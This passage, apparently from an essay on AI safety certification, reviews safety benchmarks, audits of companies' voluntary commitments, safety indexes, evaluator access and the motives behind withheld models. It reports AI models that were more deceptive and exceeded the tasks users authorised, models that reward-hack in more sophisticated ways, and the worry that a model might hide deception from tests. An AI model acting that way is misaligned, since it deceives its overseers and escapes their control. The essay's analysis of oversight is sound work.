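A company that wants to look better on such a table, or to give its ISO auditor better figures, can choose tests that favour it. *Safetywashing*, a study by Ren and colleagues, found that scores on some safety tests closely followed models' general ability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, a test of ethical judgement and some tests of robustness. Scores for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and for power-seeking in text games did not follow general ability closely. On a test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

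Calibration is a good illustration, because two measures of it gave opposite answers. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Take a strong model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, and a weak one that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a measure of calibration error gives both a zero. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With *p* as both the accuracy and the confidence, it comes to

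*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

or 0.09 for the strong model and 0.24 for the weak one, where lower is better. The strong model looks safer on this score only because it knows more. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score tracked capability and that calibration error largely didn't.

Later work hasn't settled whether models become safer as they become more capable. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models across text, images and image generation because earlier evaluations had each covered only part of that range, and they call it unclear whether safety has kept pace with ability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, with mixed results on whether they cheat more often. If that is right, a low cheating rate probably isn't a by-product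 of ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for theirs. Correlating Gray Swan's rates with a capability score, as Ren and colleagues did for older tests, would be a simple way to check.

### Promises that nobody certifies

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their risks. Apple joined in 2024. No one issued a certificate for keeping the commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

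The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% can be right. Each company could earn three points, for a total of 48. Five companies scored above zero and none earned full marks, so together they earned at most 10 points, or 20.8%.

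These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company may guard its model weights well but have good security reasons not to say how. Companies can also earn points for doing very little. The highest-scoring commitment, on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaged 92.2% partly because eight of the companies made no models that generate either, and so had nothing to mark. Meta earned its point on child protection by partnering with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there.

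Companies' scores on individual indicators are more informative than their totals. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Companies report most about their models' abilities, which is safety information that also serves as advertising.

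The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades companies more broadly. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies graded F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
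| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored highest overall with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). eWeek adds that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

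The companies scored highest on publishing information and lowest on existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that could threaten humanity. Critics of trust labels would expect this, since information is easy to produce and check. The grades also reflect the institute's own concerns, and a company could fairly reply that nobody yet knows how to control an AI much more capable than people.

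The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) points out that the French company Mistral came last of the nine companies assessed, although the EU leads on AI safety regulation. This is awkward for the European brand, whose promoters present trustworthiness as Europe's advantage over the companies that ranked above Mistral. But the index favours large companies with staff to write safety frameworks, and the EU could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models when the institute published the index.

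Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The top grade was also a C+ in the previous index, in December 2025, when OpenAI shared it with Anthropic. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation at the time and said the companies were in "a race to the bottom", according to a Los Angeles Times story on Magzter. OpenAI's slip to a C may mean little, because its score is only 0.02 short of a C+.

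### Models and training runs that companies held back

Within months, the companies that had softened their promises to pause did hold things back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

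No certificate required OpenAI to withhold the model. Withholding it passes the working test for substance, since a model that nobody can use can't misbehave under any conditions, tested or not. But the decision depended on OpenAI's own tests catching the fault, and a model that hid its deception better might have gone on sale. OpenAI also gave up little, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

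In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

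That estimate measures how much time the delay gives the world, which is very little. It is less useful for judging whether the next model will be safer, which depends on what Anthropic's engineers do with the six weeks. An earlier step is easier to connect with how models behave. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's incidents, reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for getting results, because of what that training was teaching its models to do. A firm that cared only about passing tests would have had little reason to stop, since this kind of training also teaches models to score well.

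### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

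An assessor who works inside a company can compare what the company tells outsiders with its own records, which TÜV Rheinland failed to do at PIP. This might expose problems that a certifier who reads policies once a year would probably miss, such as a release that went ahead over the safety team's objections or an unpublished test with a worse result than the published one.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank examiner works for a regulator and stays whether or not the bank agrees, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends heavily on the redactions. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing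 finding unless the assessor may say what kind of information is missing. A delay matters too, because a warning about a model helps customers much less once they have installed it.

The US government has asked more companies for something similar. In December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

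The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticize for providing no way to monitor whether companies kept them. But the companies will hire the auditors, as in the applicant-pays arrangement. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so a company may choose its auditor a month before it is settled what the auditor should check. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that the public can verify, but the public would be no better informed than in 2023 if auditors reported only to their clients.

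Signing the accord also does not show how a company's models behave now. The signatories include OpenAI and Google, which made the best and worst models in Gray Swan's cheating test, and SpaceX, which now owns the maker of Grok 4.7.

### Liability, regulation and staff

A company may hold back a model because its managers care about safety, or because releasing it would cost more than waiting. If fixing a fault takes six weeks and each week of delay costs 5 in lost sales, waiting costs 30. Releasing the model with the fault adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the company 400, an expected loss of 40. A company that cared only about its shareholders would therefore wait. If it expected to bear only half of the damage, its expected loss would be 20 and it would release the model. The company's reward for avoiding accidents is *q* in the diverted-effort model.

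Concern about liability would explain OpenAI's decision quite well. The company had already been through the break-in at Hugging Face, and it reportedly withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and exceeding its authority, the kind of faults that lead to another incident. State attorneys general are also suing OpenAI over its safety claims, so releasing a model that had failed the company's own alignment tests would have given them evidence.

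Fear of regulation, or a wish to shape it, fits Anthropic's delay better. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed legislation for the leading developers, including outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A company can argue for such a law more persuasively if it has already slowed down, and the law would impose similar burdens on its rivals. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The accusation has some force because established companies can often afford compliance better than new ones. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic would delay its own training before any law existed, when its rivals were free to carry on.

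Employees also influence how AI companies behave, though less visibly. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and any of the large companies would hire them, so a company that its own researchers consider reckless could lose them to a competitor. Because employees know what their company does, this would give it a reason to do safety work that customers never see, including alignment research. But the letter was addressed to the government, and there is no public evidence that staff pressure stopped a particular release or training run.

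Customer pressure is the motive with the least evidence, though it is the one that promoters of a trustworthy-AI brand would most like to find. Neither company said that buyers had asked for its delay. Both acted after a summer of incidents and while Washington was debating new rules. Their earlier written promises seem to have mattered little, since both companies had been weakening them. The pressures of 2026 were strong enough to delay a release or a training run for weeks, but it is not yet known whether they could do so for a year.
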